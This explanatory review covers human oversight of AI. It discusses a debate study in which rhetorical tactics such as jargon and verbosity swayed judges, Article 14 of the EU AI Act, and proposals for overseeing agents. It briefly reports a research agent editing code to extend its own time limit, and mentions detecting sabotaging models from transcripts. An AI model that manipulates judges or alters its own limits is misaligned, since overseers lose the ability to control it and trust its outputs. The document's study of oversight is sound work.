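A debater might win with better rhetoric rather than better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

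In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics:

- Anchoring, which keeps returning to information from the start of the debate
- Verbosity, which makes the argument longer
- Fallacies, such as presenting only two possibilities when there are more
- Jargon, which makes the argument sound more expert

The tactics moved judges towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. This resembles a change in the criterion, because the tactics made one verdict more likely without giving the judges a better reason for it. Estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The researchers kept only the debates in which a tactic changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so a randomly chosen attempt might work less well.

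Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side resisted the tactic better, choosing that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But only 30% of judges identified it, and people asked to look for a tactic after giving their verdict may more easily see one in an argument they have already rejected.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect, but their design can't separate it from differences between the stories, because the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The same gap would appear if the first two stories were easier. Reversing the order within each story would settle this, and giving half of the judges each order is an easy precaution either way.

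Of the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Like the raters who benefited from quotations, they may have done better because they looked at what supported the argument, not just the argument itself. Physical evidence may also have pointed to the right answer in the easier stories. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies separately, but have not tested them.

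### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine and recruitment. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
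- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

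Article 14 describes the abilities an overseer should have, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch and no maximum share of correct outputs they may reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly criticizes governance frameworks in general for doing little to address whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision.

The duty concerning automation bias is a good example. Jain and colleagues' raters had read repeated warnings that the assistant could be wrong and still followed it too often, so being aware of the risk is apparently not enough. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and set procedures for overriding the AI. The procedures may well help, but a dashboard that shows an AI's reasoning beside its verdict could increase the bias it is supposed to reduce.

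### Proposals for overseeing agents

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems and isn't specific to agents. Several publications from 2026 propose ways to oversee an agent that takes hundreds of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action. It recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that they review actions in batches and get help from other AIs. Developers could relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. When an agent delegates to subagents, whoever runs the orchestrator should be responsible for overseeing the whole chain.

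Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, base their recommendations on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that overseers can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control its behaviour. For example, a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They want developers to make it easier to connect an agent's output to the work behind it, and to let users set limits before the agent starts. They also want employers to give overseers time, training and authority, and to secure the right to inspect records after an incident.

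They also warn that limits can fail. When Sakana AI tested an agent that automates research, the agent tried to extend the time limit on its experiments by editing the code. They argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

Gaube and colleagues divide the work among several groups. Some correct individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many tasks and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. This division could have helped in the heart-sound trial, where individual physicians rarely reported the AI's decline. Someone who compared its answers with confirmed diagnoses across many patients would have been much more likely to notice it.

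Researchers have tested some of these ideas with people, but usually only in part:

| Proposal | Closest evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Connect an agent's output to the work behind it | Twelve people caught no more errors with a redesigned trace interface than with the standard one |
| Use AI to assist overseers | Quotations helped raters until they had more practice, while results for debate were mixed |
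| Review actions in batches | One researcher picked out all three saboteurs among five models from about 2,100 transcripts |
| Relax approval as an agent proves reliable | No direct test, but few physicians reported that a once reliable AI had got worse |
| Divide oversight between several groups of people | No direct test |

The proposal to relax approval carries the most risk if it is wrong. An agent's record is evidence about the tasks it has already done, and the agent may fail when the tasks or the underlying model change. By then, its overseers would be seeing fewer of its actions and expecting fewer mistakes.

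Organisations can test their own overseers without waiting for more research. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how many problems overseers detect, how well they intervene, how long this takes, how demanding it is and whether the system recovers. It points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action, so each point of review needs its own test. Neely suggests planting known errors in the work that reviewers check.

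An organisation can measure H with planted errors and F with a sample of work known to be correct. It needs both, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It also needs a fairly large sample. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%, while catching 80 of 100 would narrow the range to about 71% to 87%.
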